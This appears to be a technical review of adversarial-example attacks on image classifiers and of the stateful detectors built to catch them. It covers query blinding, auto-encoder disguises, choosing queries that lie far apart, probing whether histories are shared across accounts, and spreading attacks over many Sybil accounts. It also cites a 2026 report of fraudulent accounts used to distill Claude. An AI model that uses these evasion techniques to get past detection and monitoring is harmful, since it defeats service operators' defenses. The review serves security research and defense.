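# Adaptive attacks that defeat stateful query-detection defenses

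## How query attacks work and how a detector watches for them

Stateful query detection defends a machine-learning classifier that people use over a network, such as an image-labelling service. The operator records the inputs that users send, compares each new input with that record, and intervenes when it is too similar to an earlier one. This is meant to stop an attacker from finding an adversarial example, which is an input with a change that a person would hardly notice but that makes the classifier give the wrong answer. An attacker who cannot see the classifier's internals has to find that change by trial and error, and the inputs they try tend to be near-copies of one another.

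A stateful detector, also called a stateful defense model (SDM), uses earlier inputs to evaluate each new one, whereas most defenses against adversarial examples evaluate each input on its own. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed the first such detector. Other researchers have since broken these detectors, repaired them and broken them again. Most of the breaks used adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defense in mind.

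### Adversarial examples and black-box access

Write f for the classifier, x for an image and y for its correct label. In the notation of Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, an adversarial example is any x_adv for which

f(x_adv) ≠ y and ‖x_adv − x‖ ≤ ε.

The perturbation budget ε limits how much the attacker can change an image, as measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single pixel value, while the ℓ2 norm measures the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 lets each value change by about 13 of the 255 steps in a normal image file. In an untargeted attack, the attacker succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack is harder because it requires one particular wrong label.

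The second condition, that the altered image stay close to the one the attacker starts from, makes these attacks both difficult and detectable. Chen, Carlini and Wagner point out that an attacker who would accept any misclassified image hardly needs an attack, because a classifier that is right 92 percent of the time should misclassify about one in 13 ordinary images.

An attacker who holds a copy of the model (the white-box setting) can calculate its gradient, which measures how the model's error changes as each pixel changes, and use it to alter the image. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Score-based attacks use the probability that the model assigns to each class, while hard-label attacks, also called decision-based attacks, use only the winning label. Hard-label attacks can need far more queries. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited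 Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reports targeted attacks on a classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The median successful attack took 11,550 queries with scores and 2.7 million with labels alone. Later hard-label attacks needed only thousands or tens of thousands.

### Three operations and six attacks

Feng and colleagues break query attacks down into three operations: estimating a gradient, taking a step, and locating the decision boundary, which is the surface where the predicted label changes.

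To estimate a gradient, the attacker adds small random noise to the current image many times over, submits every noisy copy, and sees which noise patterns pushed the score in the desired direction. A weighted average of the patterns then stands in for the gradient:

g ≈ (1/nσ) · Σ F(x + σuᵢ) uᵢ

Here n is the number of copies, the uᵢ are random directions, σ sets the size of the noise and F is the score. A hard-label attacker can't see F, so they replace it with +1 if the copy got the desired label and −1 if it didn't. This works only near the decision boundary, because elsewhere all the copies get the same label and the average gives no information about direction.

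To take a step, the attacker moves the current image along the estimated direction or a random one, usually by smaller amounts as the attack progresses. To locate the boundary, the attacker runs a binary search between an image with the wrong label and the original, which has the right one. Each query tests the midpoint, and the search continues in the half whose two ends still have different labels. *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) traces these techniques, which predate their use against neural networks, to work from 1997 onwards on removing hidden watermarks from images. The "classifier" in that work was a watermark detector that the attacker could query but not inspect.

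Six attacks built from these operations recur throughout the research on stateful detectors. Two, NES and Square, need scores. NES ("natural evolution strategies"), from Ilyas and colleagues, estimates a gradient and takes a step along it, with no boundary search. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced Square, which only takes steps. It recolours a randomly placed square of pixels, keeps the change if the score improves, and moves to smaller squares over time.

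The other four attacks use only the model's labels. Boundary, from Brendel and colleagues' *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), takes random steps along the decision boundary and then moves back towards the original image, so it steps and locates the boundary without estimating a gradient. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) proposes HopSkipJump, or HSJA, as a faster successor that uses all three operations in every round. QEBA (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) also uses all three, but draws its noise from a smaller family of patterns, such as smooth, low-frequency ones, so that each query reveals more about the gradient. SurFree, by Maho and colleagues, does not estimate gradients. It steps in random directions and, when one works, runs a binary search along an arc to get as close to the original as it can.

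### Why the queries look alike

By default, NES estimates each gradient from 50 noisy copies of an image, with noise of standard deviation 0.001. For example, an attacker might run NES on an image from CIFAR-10, a common test set of small colour pictures, each with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1. One brightness step in an ordinary image file is 1/255, or about 0.004, so the noise typically changes a pixel value by about a quarter of a step. If the attacker saved the copies as ordinary image files, rounding would erase roughly 95 percent of the changes.

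In ℓ2 distance, each copy lies about 0.001 × √3072 ≈ 0.055 from the image it came from, and two copies lie about 0.078 from each other. Unrelated images are much farther apart. Chen, Carlini and Wagner calculated that a detector working on raw pixels would flag only 0.1% of CIFAR-10 training images if it flagged every query whose average distance to its 50 nearest earlier queries was below 5.069. The noisy copies are about 65 times closer together than that threshold.

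The other two operations also produce queries that are close together. A NES step at the default setting moves each pixel value by 0.01, an ℓ2 distance of about 0.55, so the next 50 copies are close to the last 50. The median attack uses 11,550 queries, or around 230 such batches. In a binary search, the gap between successive queries halves with each step. For a CIFAR-10 image under the ℓ2 norm, HopSkipJump stops after 18 halvings, when the gap is less than a hundred-thousandth of the starting distance. It then sends 100 noisy copies in the first round, and the number increases in proportion to the square root of the round number, reaching 500 by round 25.

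An attacker who tries to avoid detection by sending fewer copies or spreading them out gets a worse estimate of the gradient. The estimates are already poor. For a 224 × 224 colour image, Li and colleagues put the expected cosine similarity between the true gradient and an estimate from 100 queries at about 0.02, where 1 would be a perfect match. Their smaller family of patterns raised it to about 0.06. Spreading the copies out makes the estimate worse because a gradient describes the model's behaviour in the immediate neighbourhood of a point. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. Larger noise made the copies harder to detect, but following the resulting gradient raised the model's error by less. Much of the later contest between attackers and defenders is over how far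 apart the copies can be before the attack stops working.

### The detector's pipeline

Published detectors use different components but share a general structure, which Feng and colleagues describe. A feature extractor first turns each incoming image into a shorter description. The extractor may be a neural network that maps similar-looking pictures to nearby points, or a hash function that calculates a compact fingerprint from the pixels. Chen, Carlini and Wagner give two reasons not to compare raw pixels, though doing so would be simpler. A slight rotation greatly changes the pixel distance even though the picture looks the same, and the operator would have to store complete copies of users' images.

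The detector then compares the description with those in its query store, a record of past queries. The 2019 detector keeps a separate store for each account, whereas Blacklight, a later design, keeps one for all users. Either store is finite, so the operator must eventually clear it or drop old entries. A similarity procedure measures the distance from the new description to the nearest stored entry, or the average distance to several nearest entries. If that distance falls below a threshold, this counts as a collision, and the detector acts. Otherwise, the query passes to the classifier and the user gets a normal answer. The detector also adds the new query to the store.

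When a detector finds a collision, meaning a query too close to an earlier one, the defense has three main options. The first is to ban the account, which ends the attack until the attacker opens another account. Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggest waiting a random number of queries before the ban, so that the attacker cannot tell which query triggered it. The second is to reject only the query. This is less harsh on honest users and does not depend on accounts being hard to get, but every rejection reveals a collision to the attacker. The third is to hide the collision by returning a substitute answer, such as a random label or noisy scores. Feng and colleagues see two problems with this option. An attacker could study the distribution of the answers and work out which ones are fake. A random label can also give the attacker a misclassification with zero perturbation, because sending the same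 unaltered image twice may return a wrong label the second time.

### Setting the threshold

A higher distance threshold catches more attack queries but also flags more harmless ones. Operators therefore choose the threshold based on the false positive rate they will accept, which is the share of harmless queries flagged. Chen, Carlini and Wagner set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1 percent of the CIFAR-10 training set if all the images were streamed through it in random order. They added that a real service might need a lower rate. At a million harmless queries a day, 0.1 percent is a thousand false alarms. The estimate also depends on the sample resembling real traffic. Someone who uploads ten photographs of the same dog in the same chair sends queries that are far more alike than random training images.

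This procedure fixes the false positive rate and promises nothing about the detection rate, the share of attack queries that the detector flags. Hooda and colleagues worked out how the two constrain each other, beginning with a toy detector that rounds every pixel value to the nearest whole number and flags a query if it rounds to exactly the same result as an earlier one. Call the attacker's noise δ, the detection rate α_det and the false positive rate α_fp. Their derivation gives

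α_det ≤ 1 − P(‖δ‖∞ > 0.5) · (1 − α_fp).

The probability in the middle is the chance that the noise moves at least one value by more than half a unit, which changes how that value rounds even from the starting position that most favors the defender. With tiny noise, that chance is near zero and the detector can catch almost everything. As the noise grows, the maximum detection rate falls, and the defender can raise it only by accepting more false positives. Tests of two published detectors on samples of up to a million images showed the same pattern.

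### Measuring an attack, and why it has to be adaptive

Most papers mainly report the attack success rate, which is the share of test images for which the attacker finds a valid adversarial example within a query limit. Feng and colleagues allow 100,000 queries per image and, for ordinary photographs, a perturbation budget of 0.05. They also report the average number of queries, but only over successful attacks, so an attack that succeeds only on a few easy images can appear to need few queries. Papers on detectors that ban accounts often count detections instead, because the attacker loses an account each time.

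An attack with identical behaviour can score 100 percent in one paper and zero in another, because papers differ in how they treat detection. Chen, Carlini and Wagner let a standard attack continue after each detection and count how many accounts it would have used up. Feng and colleagues stop a standard attack at its first collision and record a failure.

A low success rate for standard attacks is weak evidence that a detector works. The noise and step sizes in these attacks were tuned against classifiers with no detector, so there was no reason to keep queries apart. An attacker can change these defaults, so a detector that catches noise of 0.001 may miss the same attack with different settings. Many white-box defenses also looked strong until somebody wrote an attack for the specific defense. For this reason, Chen, Carlini and Wagner treated the detection of existing attacks as a first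 step and then attacked their own detector. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) argues more generally that a defense's balance between robustness and ordinary accuracy can be measured reliably only against a properly adaptive attacker.

### Attacks that send no queries

Adversarial examples often transfer between models. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) describes how an example made on one neural network can fool another with a very different structure, provided that the two learned from similar data. An attacker can therefore train a substitute model, attack it with full white-box access, and send the target only the finished image. A stateful detector then has no series of similar queries to find, whatever its threshold or feature extractor.

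This makes the attack less reliable. Li and colleagues note that the method requires a large amount of suitable training data and is not guaranteed to succeed. Targeted examples transfer especially badly. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attack on a commercial classifier in which only 18 percent of them transferred. Some attackers build the substitute from the target's answers, which does require queries. Hooda and colleagues observe that one common way of doing this creates each new query by slightly altering an old one, and a detector may notice the similarity.

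To counter pure transfer attacks, Chen, Carlini and Wagner added a second defense, ensemble adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from adversarial examples made on several other models. On CIFAR-10, it cut the success rate of one simple untargeted transfer attack from 73.8 to 14.4 percent, and of a stronger targeted one from 18.8 to 1.0 percent. It also raised the classifier's error rate on ordinary images from 7.8 to 14.6 percent.

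## The first detector and the attempt to disguise queries (2019)

Chen and colleagues relied on the detector itself to stop attackers who do send queries. They designed it for a service that returns only labels and requires every user to open an account, with a small hurdle such as providing a phone number or a credit card. An attacker loses an account with each detection, so most of the 2019 results are given as the number of detections per adversarial example.

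An earlier system, PRADA, had used query histories for a related purpose, to detect attempts to copy a model. It raised an alarm when the distances between queries stopped following a bell curve. But it compared raw pixels, and an attacker could restore the bell curve by adding dummy queries.

### Learning which images look alike

The detector's feature extractor is a small convolutional network that turns a CIFAR-10 image into 256 numbers, called its encoding. Chen and colleagues first trained the network as an ordinary classifier, which reached 76 percent accuracy. They then replaced its last layer and trained it again on pairs of images. In a positive pair, one image is a slightly altered copy of the other, for example rotated or brightened. In a negative pair, the two are different pictures from the training set. Writing e for an encoding, the training minimises a contrastive loss:

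L = ‖eᵢ − eₚ‖² + max(0, m² − ‖eⱼ − eₙ‖²)

Images i and p form the positive pair, and their part of the loss shrinks as their encodings move closer together. Images j and n form the negative pair, which adds to the loss only when its encodings are less than a margin m apart. Chen and colleagues chose m = √10, or about 3.16. Two unrelated images at a distance of 2 therefore add 10 − 2² = 6 to the loss, while two at a distance of 4 add nothing.

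For each new query, the detector finds the k = 50 nearest encodings in the same account's query store and averages the 50 distances. If the average is below the threshold, the service bans the account and can empty its store. Feng and colleagues, who later tested the detector in its original configuration, give the threshold for the 0.1 percent false positive rate as 1.44. False positives may be more common in practice where harmless images resemble one another, as with the security-camera stills mentioned in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026).

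Using k = 50 neighbours is a compromise. A harmless image may have one or two close neighbours by chance but rarely has dozens, so averaging over more neighbours allows a higher threshold at the same false positive rate. This gain levels off at around 50, and a larger k takes longer to compute and delays the first possible detection, because the detector needs k stored queries before it can flag anything.

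### NES and Boundary without a disguise

Chen and colleagues first ran targeted versions of two standard attacks, NES and Boundary, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. In label-only NES, the attacker starts from a picture of the target class and moves it towards the original image until no pixel value differs by more than the budget. The attacker needs scores to estimate a gradient but sees only labels. They therefore make four noisy copies of the current image, request the labels of 50 points around each copy, and use the share with the target label as that copy's score. One gradient estimate takes 200 queries, all from a tiny region.

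Both attacks eventually succeeded on every image. NES needed 325,200 queries on average and triggered 6,377 detections, while Boundary needed 14,720 and triggered 288. The detector caught both attacks about once every 51 queries, which is the minimum because the store must hold 50 queries before another can trigger a detection.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) found that the 2019 detector flagged only 1.0 to 1.8 percent of the queries in five attacks. The minimum also helps to explain this low rate, because a detector that empties its store after every detection can flag at most one query in 51, or just under 2 percent.

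### Blinding and revealing

Chen and colleagues then designed an attack on their own detector. They called it query blinding, after blind signatures, a cryptographic method that lets someone sign a message without seeing its contents. In query blinding, the attacker tries to learn f(x), the label of an image x, without ever sending x. A randomised blinding function produces one or more altered images, each at least a set distance from x:

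b(x; r) = {x′₀, x′₁, …, x′ₙ}

Here r stands for the random choices. The attacker sends the altered images and applies a revealing function, ρ, to the answers:

ρ(f(x′₀), …, f(x′ₙ)) ≈ f(x)

In most of the 2019 tests, b produces a single altered image and ρ passes on its label. The attacker assumes that a slightly brightened or rotated image of a dog still gets the label "dog".

Suppose an attacker wants labels for two noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image, and the copies are 0.08 apart. The attacker adds 0.05 to every pixel value of one copy and subtracts 0.04 from every pixel value of the other. The two images sent to the service are about 5.0 apart (0.09 × √3072), more than 60 times the original distance. The service labels the brighter one "dog" and the darker one "cat", and the attacker records those labels for the undisguised copies.

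The darkening may change the classifier's label from dog to cat when the noise alone would not have, and the attacker cannot tell whether it did. The detector may also still match the darkened image to the original, because its encoder was trained on positive pairs that differed only in brightness and so tends to give both images similar encodings.

### Eight ways to alter an image

An attacker can also spread the queries out without a separate blinding function, by widening the region around each noisy copy from which NES samples points. Chen and colleagues raised the region's radius from 0.001 to 0.064, which increased the average ℓ2 distance between an image and its sampled points from 0.032 to 2.32. They then replaced this sampling with each of eight image transformations, set to move an image by the same 2.32 on average. They also tried requesting labels for two points around each noisy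 copy instead of 50, to leave fewer near-duplicates in the store.

| Transformation | Random range | Success, 2 labels | Detections, 2 labels | Success, 50 labels | Detections, 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | up to ±0.064 per value | 1% | 308 | 15% | 8,895 |
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation 0.095 | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| Translation | up to 0.45 pixels each way | 4% | 131 | 28% | 5,756 |
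| Rotation | up to 3.2° each way | 7% | 198 | 50% | 5,784 |
| Crop and resize | up to 4% off each edge | 7% | 119 | 43% | 4,895 |
| Contrast | factor of 0.55 to 1 | 23% | 219 | 23% | 4,966 |
| Scaling of all values | factor of 0.83 to 1.17 | 27% | 246 | 83% | 6,614 |
| Brightness | up to ±0.09, same for all values | 55% | 264 | 45% | 5,447 |

Each test used the same 100 images and target classes. The limit was 200,000 queries per image with two labels and 5 million with 50 labels. The detection counts are averages over successful attacks only.

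The uniform noise row shows NES with the wider radius. It did badly, perhaps because noise of up to 0.064 per value is larger than the biggest change allowed in the finished adversarial example and obscures the detail the attacker is trying to build up. Gaussian noise failed completely, but that comparison may be unfair because a standard deviation of 0.095 moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 5.3, more than twice the intended distance.

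Brightness blinding did best with two labels, at 55 percent success and 264 detections, compared with 6,377 detections for standard NES. Most of that reduction came from requesting fewer labels, since brightness blinding with 50 labels per noisy copy still set off 5,447 detections.

The averages also exclude failed runs. If the 45 unsuccessful brightness runs all reached the 200,000-query limit, each would have used about 3,900 accounts. Spreading those accounts over the 55 successes raises the average per adversarial example from 264 accounts to roughly 3,500. An attacker who gave up earlier on difficult images would use fewer accounts, but would first have to learn when to give up.

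At this strength of disguise, a detector that compared raw pixels by ℓ2 distance caught almost exactly as many queries as the one with the learned encoder, because its threshold of 5.069 was well above 2.32. Chen and colleagues therefore strengthened three of the transformations until they moved an image by 5.10 on average, just past the pixel threshold. They also made the noise that separates the four copies ten times larger. The pixel detector's detections fell to 60 for brightness, 88 for scaling and 85 for contrast, while the full detector still made 481, 504 and 375, four to eight times as many.

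This is good evidence that the encoder helps, but the test favored the defender. Chen and colleagues trained the encoder on the same eight transformations they then used to attack it, with the settings from the weaker round. An attacker might do better with a transformation the encoder wasn't trained on.

### A disguise that the attacker trains

For a disguise of that kind, Chen and colleagues used an auto-encoder, a neural network that normally learns to reproduce its input. Theirs, written α(x; r), produces a different version of the image for each random r, and they trained it to keep the label while making the versions as different as possible. It minimises

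ℓ(x) = H(f(α(x; r)), f(x)) − c · min(‖α(x; r₁) − α(x; r₂)‖², d²)

The cross-entropy H grows as the classifier's output for the disguised image moves away from its output for the original. The term after the minus sign rewards distance between two disguises of the same image, and Chen and colleagues set its weight c to 1. Without the cap d, the network could keep increasing the reward by pushing the disguises farther apart, even if this changed the classifier's label. With d = 10, distances of 4, 10 and 15 give rewards of 16, 100 and 100.

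The attacker can't train against the real classifier because its internals are secret, so Chen and colleagues trained a substitute on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training data. They gave the attacker more of an advantage in choosing the cap, trying values from 2 to 20 and keeping the one that best fooled the detector. A real attacker would have had to use up accounts to find that value.

NES with the auto-encoder was the best targeted attack in the 2019 tests. It succeeded on 76 percent of images, with an average of 13,400 queries and 97 detections, so the detector needed 138 queries for each detection instead of 51. The pixel detector caught the attack only 12 times. The difference makes sense because the auto-encoder's loss rewards distance between pixels and does not include the similarity encoder. Chen and colleagues suggest that training the auto-encoder to fool substitute similarity encoders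 might improve it.

### Choosing queries that are far apart

Randomly disguised queries can resemble each other by chance. The probability that at least two do grows quickly with the number of queries, just as a group of only 23 people is more likely than not to include two who share a birthday. An attacker can reduce this risk by checking each new image against a private record of earlier queries, then discarding it and drawing another if it is too close to an old one.

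Chen and colleagues found a better method, in which the attacker generates many candidate images before sending any. The method treats each candidate as a point in a graph and connects two points if their images are closer than a threshold τ. For a simple detector that flags any query too close to a stored one, the attacker wants the largest set of points with no two connected, known as the maximum independent set.

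For example, suppose candidate A is close to B, C and D, but B, C and D are far from one another. An attacker who checks one image at a time and starts with A can't send any of the others. An attacker who looks at the whole graph first would drop A and send the other three. Finding the largest set of images that are all far from one another is computationally intractable in general, and even guaranteeing a good approximation is hard. But simple approximate methods found sets about twice as large as the one-at-a-time method did.

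The real detector averages over 50 neighbours and uses a secret encoder, so the attacker has to rely on pixel distances and an approximate rule. Chen and colleagues report that the selection still reduced detections, though they give no separate figures for it.

### Boundary variants and the hybrid attack

The Boundary attack was harder to disguise. When Chen and colleagues made its steps large enough to avoid detection, the attack no longer converged. They also replaced its random directions with Perlin noise, a smooth, cloud-like pattern from computer graphics that had helped Boundary in earlier work with small query limits. With up to 200,000 queries per image, the noise lowered the success rate from 100 to 40 percent and raised the number of detections from 288 to 609.

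Brightness blinding, which had worked best for NES, reduced the Boundary attack's success rate to 2 percent. The attack sets its step size by estimating the shape of the decision boundary from recent answers to its queries. Random brightness changes distort those answers, so the attack shrinks its steps too far and stalls before it gets close enough to the original image. The auto-encoder did better, with 61 percent success and 240 detections.

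The hybrid attack needs fewer similar queries because it does most of the work on the attacker's own computer. The attacker queries 8,192 randomly altered versions of the image, most of them different enough from the original to avoid detection. They add some very close versions without querying them, assuming these share the original's label. They then train a substitute model on this data for a transfer attack.

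Chen and colleagues gave the attacker the best minimum distance for the queries, which a real attacker would not know because it depends on the secret encoder. The targeted version still failed, because random sampling rarely produced images of the target class. The untargeted version triggered only 82 detections but succeeded on just 14 percent of images. An attacker with the target model's training set would have done better without sending any queries. In a separate test, untargeted examples made with the same white-box method on a model trained on that set transferred 59.1 percent of the time.

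Chen and colleagues also repeated the best attacks on a classifier hardened with ensemble adversarial training, which they used to defend against transfer attacks. NES succeeded on only 17 percent of images, with 442 detections, and the hybrid attack succeeded on 5 percent. The Boundary attack was hardly affected, succeeding on 95 percent with 391 detections.

### What a stronger disguise costs

The number of accounts an attack uses is its total queries divided by its average queries per detection. A disguise saves accounts only if it raises the queries per detection by a larger factor than the total queries. The last column below is the average queries divided by the average detections.

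| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Detections | Queries per detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, standard | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 |
| NES, brightness, weaker | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 51 |
| NES, brightness, stronger | 43% | 24,500 | 481 | 51 |
| NES, auto-encoder | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 138 |
| Boundary, standard | 100% | 14,700 | 288 | 51 |
| Boundary, Perlin noise | 40% | 31,100 | 609 | 51 |
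| Boundary, brightness | 2% | 24,100 | 473 | 51 |
| Boundary, auto-encoder | 61% | 34,200 | 240 | 143 |
| Hybrid, untargeted | 14% | 8,192 | 82 | 100 |

With the simple transformations, the number of queries per detection never rose above the minimum of 51, so they did not help the attacker evade this detector, however much they changed the pixels. Stronger brightness changes made the answers less reliable, so the attack needed almost twice as many queries and triggered almost twice as many detections. The auto-encoder did hide queries, but with the Boundary attack, the need for extra queries offset much of the benefit. It took 2.8 times as many queries to trigger the detector, but the attack needed 2.3 times as many queries overall. This saved only 48 accounts, and the success rate was much lower.

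Unreliable answers quickly increase the number of queries an attacker needs. In a simple model, a disguise flips the answer between "target label" and "other label" at random with probability q. The average that estimates the gradient is then multiplied by 1 − 2q, while its random error stays about the same size. To recover the original accuracy, the attacker needs about 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many queries, which is 1.6 times as many if one answer in ten is wrong and 6.25 times if three in ten are. If half are wrong, the answers carry no information, so more queries don't help.

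Real attacks differ in how much disturbance to their queries they can tolerate. When testing Blacklight, Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the queries of several attacks on CIFAR-10, with 20 runs per setting. Score-based NES succeeded in 85 percent of runs with noise of 0.0001, 60 percent with 0.001 and none with 0.01. HopSkipJump fell from 95 to 20 percent when the noise rose from 0.0001 to 0.0005, whereas Boundary still succeeded in 85 percent of runs at 0.005. Boundary also succeeded 90 percent of the time when Li's group shifted, rotated or zoomed its queries, compared with the 2 percent that Chen and colleagues had measured with brightness changes. The two groups used different norms and different transformations, so neither figure settles how well Boundary tolerates blinding in general. In 2023, Feng and colleagues inspected failed blinding attacks and found that imprecise answers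 left them moving in no consistent direction.

### Degraded but not defeated

Chen and colleagues concluded that an attacker could "degrade the effectiveness of the defense" but not defeat it completely. Their best disguise cut detections for a targeted example from 288, with the standard Boundary attack, to 97, but it also lowered the attack's success rate. Whether 97 bans would stop an attacker depends on how cheaply the attacker can replace accounts.

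They also considered an attacker who keeps a single account and knows when the next query would trigger a detection. If the defense stores queries for 100 hours, the attacker can wait for them to clear 97 times, which takes more than a year. If it stores the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can instead push them out each time with 10,000 random images. At one commercial service's prices, this would cost about $1,500 per adversarial example, compared with about $20 for the best attack on an undefended model.

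The conclusion depends on keeping the encoder secret. An attacker can't submit an image and read its encoding, but each ban reveals a little about which images the encoder encodes similarly. Chen and colleagues calculated that the most efficient method is to send 50 queries and then continue with images that each have about a 1 in 18 chance of causing a ban. Each ban uses up one account and 68 queries, and the position of the query that caused it gives the attacker about 5.6 bits of information. They expected that an attacker would need thousands of accounts to learn enough to imitate the encoder. The defender can limit the leak further by delaying bans until fixed points in the query count.

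It also holds only for services that return labels alone. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues describe a blinding method for services that return scores, and there the detector failed. The attacker picks a random direction u and sends two images along it, at distances d and d + η from x. If y₀ and y₁ are the scores that come back, the revealing function is

ρ(y₀, y₁) = y₀ + (d/η) · (y₀ − y₁)

This extends the straight line through the two scores back to x, which works because neural networks often behave almost linearly over short distances. For example, suppose the target class scores 0.60 at a distance of 5 and 0.58 at a distance of 5.5. The score falls by 0.02 over half a unit, so the attacker estimates that the score at x is 0.60 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.80. Any error in the difference between the scores also grows tenfold, but the attacker can reduce it by averaging over several directions.

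The two images in each pair are close together, but pairs in different random directions are far apart. Most of a query's 50 nearest neighbours are therefore distant, and the other image in its pair hardly lowers the average distance. Chen and colleagues report that score-based NES succeeded against their detector with this method, and they left defending services that return scores to future work.

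## Spreading queries across accounts, and the shared history built to stop it (2019 to 2023)

An attacker with enough accounts does not need to disguise queries, because the 2019 detector only compares queries from the same account. Security researchers use the term "Sybil accounts" for multiple accounts controlled by one attacker.

### How many accounts an attack needs

If all of an attack's Q queries resemble one another, and the detector averages over k = 50 neighbours, the attack uses up about

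accounts ≈ Q / (k + 1).

For the standard attacks of 2019, this gives 6,376 accounts for NES and 289 for Boundary, each within one of the measured average.

An attacker who knows how many queries trigger a ban can avoid bans altogether. Li and colleagues, who designed Blacklight, describe an attacker who finds this limit with trial queries, then sends fewer than that from each account, say 30. At 30 queries each, the Boundary attack takes 491 accounts instead of 289, but the attacker keeps them all and can reuse them once the detector's records expire. If the service stores queries for 100 hours, the attacker can send 1,500 queries per period from just 50 accounts and finish in ten batches with nine waits between them, or about 38 days.

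Li and colleagues also tested the simpler method of moving to a new account after every ban. All eight attacks they ran on CIFAR-10 succeeded exactly as often as with no detector, between 85 and 100 percent of the time. In one example, the attacker needed 328 queries, and the detector stopped six of them.

Feng and colleagues ran six attacks against the same detector in 2023 and found that far fewer accounts were enough. The table compares their results with the two from 2019. The 2023 counts include about 50 queries and one account used in a preliminary test of how the detector stores its history.

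| Attack | Tested | Answers used | Goal | Norm | Queries | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 2019 | labels | targeted | ℓ∞ | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary | 2019 | labels | targeted | ℓ∞ | 14,720 | 288 |
| NES | 2023 | scores | targeted | ℓ∞ | 861 | 18 |
| HopSkipJump | 2023 | labels | targeted | ℓ2 | 1,063 | 21 |
| QEBA | 2023 | labels | targeted | ℓ2 | 948 | 19 |
| Boundary | 2023 | labels | untargeted | ℓ2 | 680 | 14 |
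| SurFree | 2023 | labels | untargeted | ℓ2 | 146 | 3 |
| Square | 2023 | scores | untargeted | ℓ∞ | 67 | 2 |

Square succeeded on 98 percent of images and the other 2023 attacks on all of them.

The drop from thousands of accounts to two is not a direct comparison, because NES had access only to labels in 2019 but had access to scores in 2023. The ℓ2 attacks also had a looser budget. An image in which no value changes by more than 0.05 lies at most 0.05 × √3072 ≈ 2.77 from the original in ℓ2 distance. The ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 in 2023 was also 2.77, so it allowed every image that the ℓ∞ budget allowed and many more.

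Results for Boundary show how much the goal affects the number of queries, because the algorithm is the same. It needed 14,720 queries for a targeted example under the ℓ∞ budget. With no detector in place, Li and colleagues measured 6,082 for a targeted example under the ℓ2 budget, and the untargeted version in 2023 took about 630 after subtracting the preliminary test. Better algorithms also helped. In the same tests by Li and colleagues, HopSkipJump needed 1,205 queries for a targeted ℓ2 example, compared with Boundary's 6,082. That would cut the number of accounts from about 120 to 24.

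Feng and colleagues argue that the 2019 detector gives little protection even where accounts are hard to get, because newer attacks need just two or three. This is true if the attacker will accept any wrong label, but an attacker who wants a particular label still needs about 20 accounts.

A lower k would make each account last for fewer queries. With k = 10, the HopSkipJump attack would use about 97 accounts instead of 21. But a lower k would also raise the false positive rate, drastically according to Feng and colleagues.

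### The two-account test

Spreading queries over accounts works only if the detector keeps a separate history for each account. Feng and colleagues describe a simple test for this. The attacker opens account A and sends the same image repeatedly until the service bans the account or rejects the query. If neither happens within some limit, the service probably has no stateful detector. Otherwise, the attacker opens account B and sends the image once more. If the service reacts immediately, it must be comparing queries across accounts. If it answers normally, the attacker assumes that each account has its own store.

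Against the 2019 detector, the test takes about 51 queries on account A and one on account B, and the attacker loses account A. The query on B needn't be wasted, because the attacker can use the image that would start the attack anyway.

The test works only if the attacker can see the detector react. Chen and colleagues suggested delaying bans by a random number of queries, which makes A's limit harder to measure and could also delay the ban on B. A service could also exempt exact duplicates, since harmless users often upload the same file twice. The attacker would then have to send slightly altered copies.

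### What accounts cost

Whether needing 20 accounts, or even 6,000, would deter an attacker depends on the price of an account. Chen and colleagues quote $1.50 per 1,000 queries for a commercial service, so the 51 queries that use up an account cost about eight cents. If an account costs more than that, the attacker spends more on accounts than on queries.

Li et al. and Feng et al. both treat Sybil accounts as cheap, but neither gives a price. The evidence they cite includes research on fake accounts in social networks, where signing up is usually free. Accounts with a paid image-labelling service may cost more, particularly if each needs its own credit card.

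Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a better idea of how many accounts a determined group can get. It accuses the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's language model, Claude. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. The accounts were for distillation (training one model on another's answers), not adversarial examples.

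Still, 24,000 is almost four times the highest number of accounts that any attack in the table needs. The average of about 670 exchanges per account is also well above the 50 similar queries that the 2019 detector allows. These figures don't show what an individual would have to pay, and a company that wants to copy a leading model can justify spending much more than someone who wants one mislabelled photograph.

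### One history for everyone

The 2019 detector is too slow for the obvious repair, which is to put all users' queries in a single store. Li and colleagues found that with a million stored CIFAR-10 queries, the detector took 12 seconds to check each new one, while the classifier took 50 milliseconds. PRADA, the earlier system for detecting model theft, took 3.4 seconds and also lost accuracy, because a single query hardly changes the distribution of distances among a million. Comparing the raw pixels of one 224 × 224 image with those of a million others took 23 minutes on a six-core server.

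Perceptual hashes are compact fingerprints meant to match altered copies of a picture. They are quick to look up, but they also match different pictures of the same thing. One of them, dhash, wrongly flagged more than 10 percent of a set of Flickr photographs and 67 percent of a set of video frames.

Li and colleagues therefore wanted a fingerprint that would stay the same under the tiny changes in an attack but differ after almost any larger change. Blacklight calculates this fingerprint in four steps.

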